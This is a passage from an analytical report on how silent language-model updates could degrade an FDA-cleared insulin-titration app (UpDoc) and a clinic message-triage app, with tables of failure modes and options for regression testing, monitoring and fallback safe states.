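- By default, the dose changes by no more than 20% at a time, unless the clinician sets another limit.
- A symptom that the treatment plan doesn't cover locks the system and tells the patient to seek medical attention.
- Repeated dose reductions trigger a review by the clinician.
- A connected glucose meter can send readings directly, without a conversation.

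### Errors that pass through the split

Suppose a silent update makes the Conversation Service worse at understanding patients. The table assumes the division of work that Innolitics infers and a target range of 80 to 130 mg/dL.

| Error after the update | Does the split stop it? |
|---|---|
| The model invents an insulin dose | Yes, if patients receive only the calculated dose |
| The patient says 118 and the model records 1,180 | Yes, if the software rejects impossible readings |
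| The patient says 118 and the model records 180 | No, the dose may rise, though only within the limit |
| The patient says 62 and the model records 162 | No, the patient gets no warning of low blood sugar |
| The patient mentions feeling faint and the model records no symptoms | No, the system doesn't lock |
| The code calculates 14 units and the model tells the patient 40 | No, unless the app takes the number straight from the code |

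The 20% limit slows the harm from a misheard reading but does not prevent it. If the model kept making the same mistake, a patient on 20 units could go to 24, then 29, then about 35, unless the clinician had set a lower maximum dose. Averaging several readings would reduce the effect of a single error, but a silent update is likely to cause the same error repeatedly.

A clinician who looked at the log might not notice anything wrong, because an increase is the correct response to a reading of 180. The mistake happened before the code received the number. The app could catch it by asking the patient to confirm the recorded value. A connected meter avoids the problem for glucose but doesn't report symptoms or missed doses.

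The split still makes re-verification much easier. The manufacturer can test the dosing code once against exact expected results, and a silent model update cannot change that code. After an alarm, the manufacturer can focus on testing whether the model records each fact and repeats the dose correctly. Checking a recorded number also doesn't require a doctor, unlike deciding whether a message is urgent.

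### UpDoc's model version and change plan

Neither FDA document mentions a language model or its vendor, version or system prompt. According to Innolitics, press reports in 2024 named GPT-4 through Microsoft's Azure and two Google services, but nothing public shows what the cleared product uses. When Innolitics wrote its analysis, it was not certain that the June announcement and the December clearance concerned the same version of the device.

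The clearance includes a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). The FDA's summary mentions six categories of change but lists five, and the company's summary also lists five: default values, insulin products, dosing features, the user interface and methods of data entry. Neither summary lists replacing the language model or rewriting its prompt. A new voice interface might fit under data entry, but the company's summary limits that category to changes that leave data quality the same, and a new model may not meet that condition. UpDoc has to assess whether a change outside the plan needs a new submission.

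The plan requires every regression test to pass and the dosing logic to stay deterministic. These requirements are sensible for ordinary code, but a language model that handles each of 200 test conversations correctly 98% of the time would almost never pass all 200. Either UpDoc tests the conversation part differently or its tests mostly leave out the model, and the public documents do not show which.

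No clinical testing supported the clearance. UpDoc's founders had run a randomised trial at Stanford, in which 81% of patients reached their glucose target, compared with about 25% under usual care. However, chief executive Sharif Vakili says in Healthcare Innovation's *Is Chronic Care Management Ready for Clinical AI Agents?* that the trial used an earlier research system, so it is evidence for frequent dose adjustment rather than for any particular language model. Vakili also says that improving frontier models make such systems better, which suggests that the company expects to change models. He adds that physicians still double-check UpDoc's work, a useful safeguard during such changes.

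### Checks while the device runs

Software can catch errors that are visible in the model's reply, such as a refusal or an impossible glucose reading. But checking the reply alone won't catch an emergency that the model labels "routine", because "routine" is a valid reply.

Having a nurse review a random sample of unflagged messages catches few missed emergencies. After the update in the worked example, about 2.7 of the roughly 946 unflagged messages each day are urgent. A nurse who read 50 of them each day, on the day they arrived, would find one missed emergency a week on average.

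The clinic already has a better source of information, because staff read every message within two working days. The manufacturer could add a button labelled "should have been flagged", which staff would normally press about seven times a week, and about 19 times a week after the update. This would count the harmful error directly and cost almost nothing. However, the count would come too late for the patients included in it, and it would depend on busy staff remembering to press the button.

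A manufacturer can also test a new version in the background. The app sends each message to both the current and the new snapshot but shows staff only the current one's verdict. Within two weeks, the manufacturer has enough urgent messages for the gate with a tolerance of 2 points, and no patient has depended on the new version. Running both snapshots roughly doubles what the manufacturer pays the vendor. This method works for an announced replacement while both snapshots are available, but not after a silent update.

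### Options for the message-flagging app

UpDoc's design doesn't transfer easily to this product, because the model's output is the clinical decision. The manufacturer could have the model extract facts such as "chest pain" and "started an hour ago", then use code to assign urgency. That would make the reasoning easier to test, but if the model missed the chest pain, the patient would still be left in the two-day queue.

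Getting some of the facts without the model would be safer. The app could ask patients to tick boxes for chest pain, trouble breathing or sudden weakness, and flag every ticked message whatever the model answers. If the boxes caught 60% of the emergencies that the changed model misses, the number of missed patients would fall from 2.7 a day to about 1.1. However, patients who think they have indigestion won't tick "chest pain", and others will tick boxes needlessly, which will lengthen the same-day queue.

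A small self-hosted model could reduce some of the remaining risk. It would classify every message alongside the hosted model, and the app would flag a message if either model classified it as urgent. Suppose the self-hosted model normally adds 30 flags a day, and the silent update removes about six of the hosted model's daily flags. If the self-hosted model still flags those six messages, its additional flags rise to about 36. That increase would take about a week to stand out from ordinary variation, but nurses would still read the six messages the same day. This protects patients before anybody knows about the update, as long as the two models don't miss the same messages. The manufacturer has to verify the pair as one device and show that the clinic can handle the longer queue.

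When the monitor raises an alarm, the app should enter a safe state that doesn't depend on the hosted model. It could display a warning that flagging is unreliable, put messages with ticked boxes or a high temperature first, and show an instruction to read the rest the same day. Staff read every message eventually, so the total work hardly changes, but the clinic has to clear up to two days of backlog at once and then keep up every day. If the clinic can't do this, the self-hosted model could order the queue in the meantime, provided it has passed its own tests. The manufacturer should rehearse the switch with the clinic before release, because the safe state will fail on busy days if the clinic doesn't have enough nurses.
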